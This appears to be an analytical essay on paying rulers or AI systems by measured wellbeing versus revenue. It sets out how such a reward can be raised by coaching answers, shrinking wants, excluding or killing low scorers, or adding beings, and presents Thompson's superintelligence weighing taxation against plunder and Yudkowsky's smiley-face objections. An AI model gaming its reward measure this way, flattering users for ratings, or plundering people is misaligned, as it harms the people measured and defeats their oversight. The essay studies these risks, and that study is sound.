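# Paying a ruler or an AI by measured wellbeing: how the number can be raised by changing who is measured and what they want

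## How a reward for wellbeing works, and the five ways to earn it

People cannot easily take back the powers their government holds over them. Between elections, and in the many countries without real ones, they depend on what their rulers choose to do. They would be in a similar position if AI systems ran large parts of an economy or a state. People who cannot control a powerful government or AI system may still hope for an arrangement in which it benefits when they do.

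A *delegate* is the ruler, government or AI system to which people have handed power over their affairs. A *stake* is whatever makes the delegate gain when the people it governs do well and lose when they do badly. A king who lives on taxes has a *revenue stake*, because he can collect more from a prosperous country than from a ruined one. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this fact. A minister whose pay follows growth, incomes or employment has an *output stake*. A *wellbeing stake* ties the reward to a measure of how well people's lives go, usually their own reports. Singapore pays its ministers partly by national results, and in September 2026 its government agreed to explore adding a quality-of-life measure (Chan 2026, *Ministerial Statement by Coordinating Minister for Public Services, Mr Chan Chun Sing*).

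A wellbeing stake is appealing because a wellbeing figure looks like a direct measure of how well lives are going, whereas tax receipts and growth figures are at best a sign of it. But a wellbeing figure can rise for more than one reason. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) argues that nobody can trust a national happiness index once a government has made it the goal of policy. To judge whether that claim goes too far, we need to know what goes into the number.

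### From a life to a number

In practice, "wellbeing" nearly always means a survey answer. The standard question, in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents choose a whole number from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied", which is their *life satisfaction score*. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that also sets statistical standards. By 2023, close to 90% of its members collected life satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

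Statistics offices survey a representative sample, which the OECD wants to include at least 2,000 people and ideally 5,000 or more. Each person must answer for themselves. If scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the average from a sample of 2,000 has a standard error of under 0.05 of a point, so the survey can detect fairly small changes. The office then reports the mean rather than the median, because with only eleven possible answers the median often stays the same when people's lives change. The OECD also wants offices to publish the share of people who score 4 or below.

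These seemingly administrative choices affect the result. The British statistics office, the ONS, has found that people give more positive answers by telephone than face to face. Its main survey for these questions leaves out communal establishments, which include prisons and care homes. The OECD's recommendations cover adults and older adolescents, so young children are not counted in the average either. Nobody made these choices to flatter a government, but someone has to make them, and a delegate with enough power could do so itself.

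Economists have a compact way of writing down what happens between a life and a score. Blanchflower and Oswald (2004), in *Well-being over time in Britain and the USA*, proposed a "reported well-being function":

r = h(u(y, z, t)) + e

The term u is the person's true wellbeing, which only she can observe. It depends on her income y, her personal characteristics z and the date t. The function h turns u into an answer. It rises in steps, because someone whose life gets slightly better may keep saying 7 for a while. The error e covers, among other things, the possibility that one person's "two" is another's "three".

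For the purpose of rewards the formula needs two changes. Psychologists, as Blanchflower and Oswald report, trace self-reported wellbeing to at least four factors: circumstances, aspirations, comparisons with others, and a person's baseline disposition. Aspirations and comparisons are both standards that people hold their lives up to, so they can share one letter, w, for what people want. Everything that happens to a person from outside, income included, becomes c, for circumstances. (Disposition fits awkwardly. A sunny temperament belongs with w if it makes the same life feel better, and with h if it only makes the person say so.) The other change is to add a list of members. *The count*, N, is the set of people, or other beings, whose scores enter the measure. This gives:

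score of each member = h(u(c, w)) + e

M = (the sum of the scores of everyone in N) ÷ (the number of members of N)

M is the *average measure*. The sum by itself, before the division, is the *total measure*, T.

### Five ways to raise it

Random errors such as a rainy interview day largely cancel out over a large sample. If M rises by more than chance would explain, then c, w, h or N must have changed, and N can change either by losing members or by gaining them. So there are five routes:

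1. Better circumstances (c). Wages go up, a clinic opens, the water becomes safe to drink.
2. Changed wants (w). People come to hope for less, or for something cheaper to supply, and the same life now satisfies them more.
3. Changed answers (h). Life and feeling stay as they were, and people report a higher number because of the wording, the interviewer, some coaching or plain fear.
4. Exclusion (N shrinks). Low scorers die, emigrate, or live somewhere the survey no longer goes.
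5. Addition (N grows). New members enter who score above the average.

William James described the idea behind changed wants in 1890. In a chapter reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, he wrote self-esteem as a fraction, success divided by pretensions, and pointed out that one can raise it by lowering pretensions as well as by increasing success. Self-esteem is narrower than life satisfaction, but the same arithmetic applies, so u can rise because c improved or because w fell to meet it.

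Most of the tricks that Frey and Gallus attribute to a government with a happiness target fit one of the five routes. Rearranging the questions changes h. Leaving out prisoners shrinks N, and including tourists enlarges it. Following up only with the non-respondents who are probably happy excludes the probably unhappy ones, though less visibly. Altering answers after the interview belongs with changed answers, although the respondent plays no part in the change. Frey and Gallus also list replacing the index with a more favourable one. This falls outside the five routes, which assume that the formula is fixed and are unnecessary for a delegate that can rewrite it.

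Respondents can also change the number without the delegate's help. Frey and Gallus expect that once people know a government is judged by the index, its opponents will understate their happiness and its supporters will overstate theirs. This also changes h, and may push M in either direction.

### A hundred islanders

Suppose a delegate governs an island of 100 people. Eighty of them score 7 on wellbeing and twenty score 3, so the total is 560 + 60 = 620 and the mean is 6.2. The delegate can improve the lives of the twenty enough to raise each of their scores by a point, drop the twenty from the count, coach all 100 islanders to answer one point higher, or bring 100 new beings into the count who each score 9.

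| What the delegate does | Members of the count | Mean | Total | Share scoring 4 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 6.2 | 620 | 20% |
| Helps the twenty by one point | 100 | 6.4 | 640 | 20% |
| Drops the twenty | 80 | 7.0 | 560 | 0% |
| Coaches everyone up one point | 100 | 7.2 | 720 | 20% |
| Adds 100 beings who score 9 | 200 | 7.6 | 1,520 | 10% |

Changing what people want doesn't need its own row, because the figures would be the same as for helping them. If the delegate persuades the twenty to expect less from life, and each then sincerely answers 4, the mean is again 6.4 and the total 640. Nobody could tell from the published figures whether the delegate had helped the twenty or lowered their expectations.

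Of the four acts, real help raises the mean least, by a wide margin. To earn as much by helping the twenty as by dropping them, the delegate would have to raise each of them from 3 to 7. To match the effect of the 100 newcomers, it would have to raise all twenty to 10, the top of the scale.

The effect sizes are assumed. Coaching might shift answers by a tenth of a point instead of a whole one, and dropping twenty people might provoke a revolt against the delegate. The table lists the reward each act would earn. What a delegate would actually do also depends on each act's drawbacks and on whether the delegate cares about anything besides the reward.

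Removing k members who score s from a count of n with mean M changes the mean by k(M − s)/(n − k). For the twenty islanders that is 20 × 3.2 ÷ 80, or 0.8. Removing anyone below the mean therefore raises it, even someone fairly content, such as an islander at 6 when the mean is 6.2. Each such removal also raises the mean against which the remaining people are compared. In a real population, where scores vary, somebody is always below the mean, so there is always an incentive to remove someone else.

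The total ranks the same acts differently. Dropping the twenty now costs the delegate 60 points and falls to last place, below doing nothing, while helping them gains 20. That is a real advantage. Coaching and addition, though, still pay better than help, and addition pays on far easier terms. Under the mean, newcomers must score above 6.2 to be worth anything to the delegate. Under the total, any score above zero will do. A hundred beings who each score 1 would bring the total to 720, the same as coaching every islander, while the mean fell to 3.6. (Whether adding such beings makes the world any better is a question on which philosophers disagree.)

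Whether the total protects the miserable depends on where zero is set. A survey score of 0 means "not at all satisfied", and nobody has asked the respondents at what score a life stops being worth having. Suppose the people paying the delegate put that point at 4 and count how far each score is above or below it. The eighty then contribute 3 points each and the twenty contribute −1 each, for a total of 220. Without the twenty, the total rises to 240, so the delegate again gains by dropping them.

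Replacing the mean with the share of people who score 4 or below would not protect the islanders either. Twenty people who rise from 3 to 4 still count toward that share, so the delegate earns nothing for helping them. It could still get a perfect result by making them disappear.

Both measures also assume that a point is worth the same anywhere on the scale. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) describes a survey experiment that asks the public about this assumption. It sets the importance of raising someone from 2 to 3 at 100 units, and respondents then judge how much each higher point matters by comparison. A measure built on such answers could give extra weight to gains near the bottom, so help for the twenty would earn more. It would still earn less than coaching, whatever the weights, because coaching raises the recorded scores of the same twenty people by the same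 step and also raises the scores of eighty others.

### When a rise is illegitimate

As a first definition, a rise in the number is *illegitimate* when the people the measure is meant to protect would not accept its cause as a benefit. On the island, those people are the original hundred. The twenty would hardly accept their own removal. Coaching wouldn't benefit them either, and it might harm them, since a person who reports 4 while living at 3 looks less in need of help. The islanders may enjoy the newcomers' company, and the newcomers may enjoy being there, but the extra 1.4 points on the mean don't reflect an improvement in any islander's life.

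Changed wants are much harder to judge. James thought that giving up one's pretensions was "as blessed a relief as to get them gratified", and most people can think of some ambition they are better off without. But people's wants also shrink to fit what they can get, and people with these *adaptive preferences* sincerely give high scores to poor lives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes wants by how they came about. It holds that satisfying a preference induced by an AI system does not amount to the flourishing that goes with an informed commitment, which the person endorses on reflection and remains free to revise. The first-pass test gives no clear verdict in such cases, because the islander may answer differently before and after the change, and the test does not specify which answer to use.

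The five routes don't divide neatly into one honest way and four dishonest ones. For example, translating the question more clearly changes h, and nobody has reason to complain. Births and immigration increase N in every country, and some of the low scorers who leave an island are glad to go.

### Who pays

When a ruler taxes a harvest, he has the grain, and no third party needs to decide that he has earned it. A reward for wellbeing exists only if someone pays it, and keeps paying it to a delegate that may by then be stronger than the payer. This is a problem for the idea, because people who can withhold a reward from their ruler already have some control over him, and giving him a stake in their wellbeing was attractive because they lacked control.

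With an AI, designers can also build the reward into its objective, the quantity that its design or training drives it to increase. The American computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed something like this early on. His slide *What is This Thing Called Love?* describes simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. In a later version, which Hibbard (2012) quotes in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, the machines would value the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. Hibbard's original slide also rules out a single value for average human happiness, because it could reinforce the killing of unhappy people.

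An AI with the reward built in needs no paymaster, but the formula is the same. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats a person's true experienced wellbeing as something an AI system cannot observe and must estimate from behaviour, feedback and language, while its own actions shape what that person will later want and believe. In the terms used above, the system that estimates u can also change w. Developers already face a mild form of this problem when they train models on human ratings. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, so a model can get high ratings without doing users much good.

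## The case for a stake in revenue

People who favour a revenue stake claim only that a ruler who lives off what his subjects produce need not love them, or think about their happiness, to treat them tolerably.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) recalls reading as a student about a monarchist in a poor village in southern Italy. The villager thought monarchy was the best kind of government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, repairs the wiring when it goes wrong. This conflicted with Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that an owner has reason to look after his property.

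### Why a bandit settles down

Olson starts from anarchy, where bandits who raid a village and move on have no reason to leave anything behind, and villagers who expect another raid have little reason to plant. Everyone would gain from order, but in a society of a million people, anyone who helps establish it gets about a millionth of the benefit and bears the whole burden of his own effort. Small bands of hunter-gatherers can agree to keep the peace, but according to Olson, nobody has ever found a large society that established order by agreement.

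Large societies usually get their order from a bandit instead. In the 1920s warlords held much of China, taxed it heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress roving bandits and defeated the large force of a bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits, although he robbed them continually and the roving bandits soon moved on. Olson's explanation is that a *stationary bandit*, who expects to rob the same people next year, collects more in the long run by taking only part of what they produce. If he also keeps other thieves out, his victims can save and invest what he leaves them, and he can tax the income this produces. He has a reason to forbid murder and maiming, since the victims are taxpayers, and to pay for other public goods when they raise taxable income enough.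 Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thinks the usual comparison of a predatory state to a wolf among elk leaves out this interest in keeping the victims productive.

Such a ruler has what Olson calls an *encompassing interest*, a stake in the society so large that harming it harms him. He looks after his subjects for his own benefit, as a rancher looks after cattle. Olson acknowledges that the self-interest that makes the bandit settle down also makes him take as much as he can. He never has enough, because there is always another army or palace to pay for.

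### How much he takes, and how much he builds

Suppose a country's output is 100(1 − t) when the ruler taxes it at rate t, because people work and invest less as the rate rises. His revenue is then 100t(1 − t).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |

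Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 50%, so a purely selfish ruler stops there. His subjects keep a quarter of the 100 they could have produced untaxed, though they would hardly have produced that much with roving bandits around. They are still badly off, but far better off than they were under the bandits.

Near the peak, lowering the rate also costs the ruler little revenue. If he cuts it from 50% to 40%, he loses 1 unit and his subjects gain 11. He would prefer the lower rate even if he valued a unit in their hands at only a tenth of a unit in his own. The argument doesn't require him to care about anyone, but caring even slightly would do a lot of good.

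The formal model of the ruler's choices comes from McGuire and Olson. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate it compactly. The autocrat chooses a tax rate t and an amount G to spend on public goods, so as to maximise

tY − G

where output Y rises with G and falls with t. One more unit of public goods costs him 1 and brings him t times the extra output. He therefore stops when the last unit adds 1/t to output, which at a 50% rate is two units. Society as a whole receives all of the extra output, so it would go on until the last unit added just one, provided that it could raise the money without discouraging work.

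A ruler who takes half of all output could build five canals, each costing him one unit, which would add 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 units to output. His share would be 3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.6. He builds the first two, breaks even on the third, and never builds the last two, although each would add more to output than it costs. His subjects cannot easily make up the difference by taxing themselves. Azfar and McGuire prove that a perfectly democratic local government under such an autocrat would levy no tax and supply nothing, because his taxes are already higher than it would want.

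The shortfall in canals has an exception. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, returned to the model and let people choose how much to work. Heavy taxation can then shrink the tax base so much that a selfish ruler invests more than a generous one would, to recover some of it.

### Why a majority takes less

A ruling majority exactly as selfish as the king would choose a lower tax rate, because its members also work for a living. If they earn a third of all market income, the king's rate of 50% would give them 25 in taxes and leave them 8.3 of their own earnings, for a total of 33.3. A rate of 25% would give them only 18.75 in taxes but leave them 18.75 of their earnings, for a total of 37.5, which is the most they could get at any rate. Everyone else would also end up with 37.5, compared with 16.7 at the king's rate.

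The more the ruling group earns in the market, the lower the tax rate that is best for it. In this example the rate reaches zero once the group earns half of all market income, because any further tax would cost its members at least as much in lost earnings as it brought in. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved more generally that a majority with market income always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does, and that one with a large enough share of that income redistributes nothing and provides the ideal level of public goods. Such a majority, which they call a "super-encompassing" interest, treats the people outside it as well as it treats itself, without any concern for them.

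A group stops taking when the last dollar it gains costs the country one dollar divided by the group's share of national income. In Olson's example, a majority earns three-fifths of national income and takes another fifth in transfers, for a total share of four-fifths, so it stops when a dollar gained costs the country $1.25. An autocrat with a 50% tax rate stops at $2. A lobby whose members receive 1% of national income can keep taking until each dollar it gains costs the country $100. The size of the stake therefore matters a great deal when choosing a delegate, and a small stake may be little better than none.

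### Long live the king

All of this assumes that the ruler expects to be in power next year. If he doesn't, he gains by seizing any asset that is worth more today than the tax it would yield during his remaining time, and by repudiating his debts and printing money. Olson observes that as the ruler's expected time in power approaches zero, his incentives become those of a roving bandit again. Subjects therefore have good reason to want their king to live long, and hereditary succession can benefit them even though the king's son is almost never the best person to rule.

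History gives the theory some support. From the first settled agriculture until about the French Revolution, most people lived under autocrats who taxed for their own benefit, and civilisation still advanced. But Olson also finds no long unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property, and no judge can make an autocrat keep a promise not to confiscate it.

Olson's assumption about motives is also open to doubt. *Are stationary bandits better?*, a 2006 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, disputes that stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao behaved like profit-maximisers. A ruler who fears rebellion more than poverty may well prefer poor, frightened subjects to productive ones. Olson himself called rational self-interest a "caricature", but kept it partly because it let him assume the same motives in dictators and democrats. A delegate that did maximise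 its takings would fit the theory better than most dictators have.

### A superintelligence that wants zinc

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies the argument to such a delegate. His superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. If people are able and willing to punish theft, the AI buys what it needs. If they can't punish theft effectively but can move their production to a rival AI, it takes a little at a time to avoid driving them away.

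The case closest to Olson's is a single AI that people can neither punish nor escape. In each period it can trade with them, tax them or plunder them. It never trades, because taxing pays better. Plunder brings in S the first time, but people who have lost everything produce less afterwards, so each later period yields only s. A tax that leaves them a reason to work yields T in every period. The AI's patience, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received a period from now. Taxing forever is then worth T/(1 − d), and plundering is worth S + ds/(1 − d). The AI prefers to tax if

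d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the future loss from ruining people, discounted by one period, and the right side is what the AI gives up today by not ruining them. With S = 100, s = 10 and T = 40, the condition becomes 90d ≥ 60, so patience, d, must be at least 0.67. At d = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and plundering 190, but at d = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plundering 110.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily because an AI with backups has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. That seems hasty, because an AI that expects its developers to replace it next year is in the same position as a dictator who expects a coup. Even an immortal AI has reason to be impatient if it can put what it seizes to work. Suppose it can turn one unit of resources into 1.5 units by the next period. A unit that arrives a period late is then worth only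 1/1.5, or 0.67, of a unit received now, which is the threshold in the example. If its resources can grow any faster, it should plunder now.

The result also depends on how much there is to plunder. If people occupy land and use energy that the AI could use directly, the first plunder might be worth 1,000, and the patience required rises to 0.97. Thompson also assumes that human output stays worth having, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at mining zinc might leave the mining to them, because its own computing power has more valuable uses. But the essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's work is worth more than the resources they use. If taxing that work ever yielded no more than the AI could still collect after plundering, no amount of patience would protect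 people.

Thompson offers a last resort for people facing an AI that has only one chance to rob them. They can produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to take, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. A moderately patient AI accepts. By his account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI does not care about the future. He also suggests that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule, since people who feel safe produce more. But this is the same promise an autocrat makes, and it is hard to see who would enforce it.

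### Why revenue is harder to fake than a survey

The delegate on the island could earn more by coaching answers than by helping anyone. A king paid in grain can't gain by inflating the count. If his clerks write down fifty sacks when the barn holds forty, he still has only forty to feed his soldiers. His officials may well cheat him, but he wants to catch them, so he has good reason to pay for honest auditors. A delegate paid by survey would prefer auditors who miss errors in its favour.

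Similarly, Thompson's AI needs real resources to make paperclips, so false entries in a ledger would not help it. It has no use for people's opinions of their lives, so it gains nothing by persuading them that they are content. But it might gain by replacing them with people who produce more.

Only a delegate that wants the goods themselves has this protection. If designers reward an AI according to a recorded revenue figure, the AI can increase its reward by falsifying the record. A minister with an output stake is in a similar position, because his bonus depends on a growth statistic and he cannot consume growth directly.

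### What nobody can tax

The first objection to a revenue stake is that it doesn't reward the ruler for benefits he cannot tax. He collects nothing when people spend an afternoon with friends or a night without pain, and he loses revenue when they rest instead of doing taxable work.

Stalin's Soviet Union shows how far a ruler can exploit this. According to Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is now online*, Olson later explained how Stalin took so much of the country's wealth without destroying the incentive to work. The state seized the land and nearly all the capital and kept wages artificially low, but it took only a small share of any extra earnings. Poverty made leisure harder to afford, and the low tax on extra earnings made extra work more worthwhile, so people worked more. Olson had already credited this system with giving Stalinist regimes a larger share of output for their own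 purposes than any previous regime.

This weakens the original argument more than it may seem to. In the worked example, the ruler stops at 50% because a higher rate would discourage work. A ruler who knew what each person was able to produce could instead demand a fixed amount, however hard they worked. Suppose output stays at 100 and people need 20 to remain alive and productive. He can demand 80, whereas the best percentage tax brought him 25. His subjects keep 20 instead of 25, and if output is proportional to hours worked, they work twice as long. Past rulers rarely knew enough to set such a demand for each person, but an AI that ran an economy might.

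Defenders of the revenue stake reply that most of what people need also makes them productive. Thompson argues that even an AI that owned people as slaves would, if it were patient, give them food, health care and education if these increased what it could extract over time, and would refrain from torture insofar as torture reduced output. Defenders can add that people may spend what they have left after tax on things that nobody taxes, although a ruler with Stalin's methods would leave them very little. The productivity argument works well for vaccines and schools, which return many times what they cost. But it doesn't cover people who are too old or too ill to work again, because relieving their pain would cost the ruler money and bring in no revenue.

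## The case for a stake in wellbeing

A wellbeing stake would give a ruler a reason to relieve the pain of someone who will never work again. Suppose a treatment costs £1,000 and raises a retired woman's life satisfaction score by 0.2 of a point for two years. A ruler who lives on taxes gets nothing back. A ruler paid £2,500 per point, per person, per year breaks even, and at any higher rate he gains. He would also gain by giving an unpaid carer a weekend off, if it raised her score and the survey included her.

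### Why happiness, of all things

Richard Layard, a British labour economist, argues in a chapter of *Wellbeing*, edited by Besley and Bucelli (2022), that wellbeing should be the goal of government. He says we can explain why health is good by pointing out that people feel lousy without it, and can justify wealth and freedom in a similar way, but we can give no further reason why it matters how people feel. He concludes that happiness, as people themselves judge it, is the overarching good, and that governments should spend each pound where it produces the most happiness.

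The argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who values freedom or justice for its own sake can also say that no further reason is needed. In the same volume, the philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that a single measure hides moral disagreements of this kind, and she would give the public several measures to debate. Even so, most people care a good deal about happiness, and few care about tax receipts except for what the money buys.

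In *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, Layard and De Neve (2023) add up everyone's wellbeing year by year, discounting future years by about 1.5% a year because the future is uncertain. They noticed that raising the birth rate would be one of the cheapest ways to increase this total, so they aim for the most wellbeing *per person born* and ignore any effect a policy has on the number of births. Dividing by everyone born also keeps the dead in the calculation. If the delegate on the island killed the twenty islanders who score 3, the year's figure would fall from 6.2 to 5.6 instead of rising to 7.0.

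Layard thinks politicians already have a selfish reason to pursue wellbeing. He cites a study of European national elections since 1974, in which a one-standard-deviation rise in life satisfaction went with an extra 6 percentage points of the vote for the government, compared with 3 for the same rise in economic growth. If he is right, elections already give governments a modest stake in wellbeing, but a delegate that nobody can vote out would need an artificial one.

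An argument for wellbeing as a goal doesn't establish that anyone should pay a ruler or an AI for raising a wellbeing score. Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *A Happy Choice*, favour life satisfaction as the measure for government, partly because it lets people judge their own lives. They acknowledge that people can lie about their satisfaction and that questionnaire design can easily manipulate the answers. But they argue that an imperfect measure can still be useful, citing the health service's quality-adjusted life year, which began as a crude survey-based tool and improved over decades of criticism. This is a good defence of using the measure for planning, but a ruler or an AI paid by the score would have a reason to resist such improvements.

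### What the delegate would do differently

A stake in wellbeing would change a government's priorities considerably. Layard estimates that lifting one person out of misery for a year costs about £10,000 by treating depression and anxiety, £30,000 by helping unemployed people find work, £100,000 by improving care for physical illness, and £180,000 by raising people above the poverty line. He calls these figures very crude, but even with a good deal of error, treating depression and anxiety would still cost less than raising people above the poverty line.

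A ruler with a revenue stake might fund some of the same therapy. According to Layard, patients work about one extra month over the next two years, and the additional income covers the cost of treating them. Either stake therefore gives a ruler a reason to fund therapy for people of working age.

A wellbeing stake and an output stake reward growth differently. Frijters and colleagues report that American incomes have risen for about sixty years without any rise in average happiness, perhaps because people compare themselves with neighbours who are getting richer too. A government with an output stake would have collected its bonus throughout. Frey and Stutzer (2010) also point out in *Happiness and Public Choice* that official output statistics value public services at what the government spends on them. A minister could therefore raise measured output by paying more for the same hospital.

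### The price of a point

Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, prices wellbeing using the *wellbeing-year*, or WELLBY, a change of one point in life satisfaction for one person for one year. Its *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY at 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a policy raises someone's score by 0.2 of a point for two years, officials count a benefit of £2,600 in each year. The retired woman's treatment, which costs £1,000, would therefore be worth £5,200 before discounting.

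Officials can also compare projects without putting a price on the benefit. In one illustrative Treasury example, a programme costs £2,000 per patient and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 of a point over the year, which works out at about £3,200 per wellbeing-year. A group programme costs £550 per patient and raises it by 0.55 of a point, which works out at £1,000 per wellbeing-year. The group programme helps each patient slightly less, but the same budget would pay for more than three times as many patients.

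The £13,000 is partly a convention. According to HM Treasury's background paper to the wellbeing guidance, the lower end of the range comes from the existing official value of a year in good health, and the upper end from estimates of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. Layard calculates that a point is worth about £100,000. A typical year of life contains about 7.5 points, so he values an extra year at up to £750,000, whereas the Treasury's figure would give £97,500. Anyone setting up a wellbeing stake would have to choose between such figures, and the choice would determine how much ordinary consumption the delegate should sacrifice for a higher score.

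When the British Treasury revised its manual for judging spending proposals in 2018, it made wellbeing the stated aim (Maclennan, *Treasury Green Book and wellbeing*, 2018). The current edition, *The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2026), keeps the wellbeing-year and refers officials to the 2021 guidance for its value. Isaac Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, gives the updated figure as £15,920 at 2024 prices. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to revise the guidance. She replied that the new edition reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing, but she announced no revision (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

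New Zealand has gone further than Britain by using a wellbeing budget since 2019, which Layard describes as a search for new policies in the areas of life that cause the most misery. Neither this budget nor the British guidance amounts to a wellbeing stake. British officials estimate a project's effect from earlier studies before ministers approve it, and nobody's pay depends on how the public answers next year. These examples show that officials can use wellbeing scores to plan, but we can learn little from them about what happens when someone is paid according to the scores.

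### Whether a 7 means anything

A stake in measured wellbeing would be pointless if people chose their ratings more or less at random. Feelings can't be observed directly, so Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, looked at what people did after giving their ratings. They used yearly surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany from 1984 to 2018, Britain from 1996 to 2020 and Australia from 2001 to 2020, with roughly 700,000 observations. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, and the researchers checked whether they had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the following year.

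They compared two models for predicting each event, one using a single satisfaction score and the other using economic and social facts, including household income, education, employment and marital status. Each pair of figures in the table shows the percentage of the variation in the event that each model accounts for, with the satisfaction model first.

| Event in the following year | Germany | Britain | Australia |
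|---|---|---|---|
| Moving home | 9.1 / 8.9 | 17.7 / 17.3 | 19.5 / 22.0 |
| Separating from a partner | 15.4 / 15.1 | 19.2 / 18.0 | 19.3 / 19.1 |
| Changing job | 10.3 / 9.0 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 20.0 / 18.6 |
| Going into hospital | 13.5 / 13.2 | 16.2 / 16.5 | 12.7 / 12.9 |

The single score does better in nine of the twelve comparisons, mostly by a small margin. It is still impressive that one number, on a scale with no units, does about as well as all the questions a statistics office would normally ask. Both models control for stable differences between people, so a cheerful temperament can't explain the result. People become more likely to leave a job when their satisfaction with it falls below their own usual level.

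The relationship between job ratings and quitting is also close to a straight line. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* gives the probability of quitting as 10% for people who rated their job 6 out of 7, with the probability rising fairly steadily as the rating falls. This supports the assumption that every point on the scale is worth the same, but can't prove it. If people exaggerated small differences near the top of the scale and were also less inclined to act on them, the two distortions could cancel and still produce a straight line. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests the more sensible standard of how close the scale's steps are to equal, since they may not be exactly equal.

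These ratings concern parts of life, whereas a wellbeing stake would normally use ratings of life as a whole, for which the evidence is more varied. Frijters and colleagues report that friends and relatives can judge a person's satisfaction fairly well, and that several measures of wellbeing predict which older people in England will still be alive six years later. Scores also change with conditions that governments influence. Frey and Stutzer describe a West German study in which moving from the region with the lowest unemployment to the one with the highest lowered private-sector employees' life satisfaction by 0.56 points, even though they had kept their jobs. Frey and Stutzer oppose making happiness a target for government, but they too regard life satisfaction as the best widely available approximation to individual welfare.

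So the scores carry real information, at least when nobody earns anything by raising them.

### Who gets a number

In principle a wellbeing stake covers everyone, whether or not they produce anything, but in practice it covers only the people surveyors interview. Retired people and unpaid carers at home are easy to include, but the main British survey misses people in care homes, and young children don't answer the question. Frijters and colleagues recognise that small children, and adults who cannot communicate, would need some other measure. Parkes proposes a separate wellbeing-year for children, because the British method has no agreed way to value changes in their lives.

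Until such measures exist, a delegate paid according to adult life satisfaction would care about a child's misery only as far as it upset the parents or lasted into adulthood. A ruler with a revenue stake has at least some interest in the child as a future taxpayer, so for children the wellbeing stake could be the narrower of the two.

### Letting the public choose the weights

The American economist Bryan Caplan has suggested paying politicians for their approval ratings, which avoids having to choose which results to reward. In *Why Not Make Politics a Real Popularity Contest?*, he complains that politicians receive the same salary however well they perform, and that any attempt to pay them for results starts an argument about whether to reward growth, happiness or peace. With approval ratings, each citizen can give as much weight as she likes to anything she cares about, including how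 other people are treated, which may hardly affect her own life satisfaction.

Caplan would also continue the payments after a politician leaves office. If a president's influence lasts five years, pollsters would keep asking about him and he would keep being paid for those five years. This addresses a problem with Olson's king, who starts to plunder when he expects to lose power. A ruler who is owed five more years of pay has a reason to leave the country in good order, although he has to trust his successors to send the money.

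Caplan himself dislikes the proposal. He thinks voters are so irrational that approval might even fall as performance improves, and he offers the scheme as a challenge to people who trust voters more. Approval ratings solve the problem of weights, but they also give the delegate more opportunities to mislead. To answer a life satisfaction question, a person only has to know how her life is going. To rate a president, she also has to work out how much of it is his doing, so he can raise his rating by taking credit for a good harvest or blaming foreigners for a bad one.

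### A machine that smiles reward

Hibbard (2001) proposed the AI version of the wellbeing stake in *Super-intelligent Machines*. The machine's basic reward is the happiness it recognises in human faces, voices and body language. The machine needs no survey, so it could in principle take account of a baby or a patient who cannot speak.

Hibbard preferred giving machines a stake in human wellbeing to giving them rules. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he argued that laws could not govern a machine that knew billions of people, just as a fixed list of instructions could not make it intelligent, and that its designers would have to shape what it valued.

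Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought that rewarding an AI for signs of happiness would be catastrophic. In a May 2003 message, which Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky argued that the AI could satisfy its goal with a euphoria drug, or with quintillions of microscopic mannequins. The design would seem to work as long as the AI was too weak to replace humans with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried. In a later book chapter, he asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

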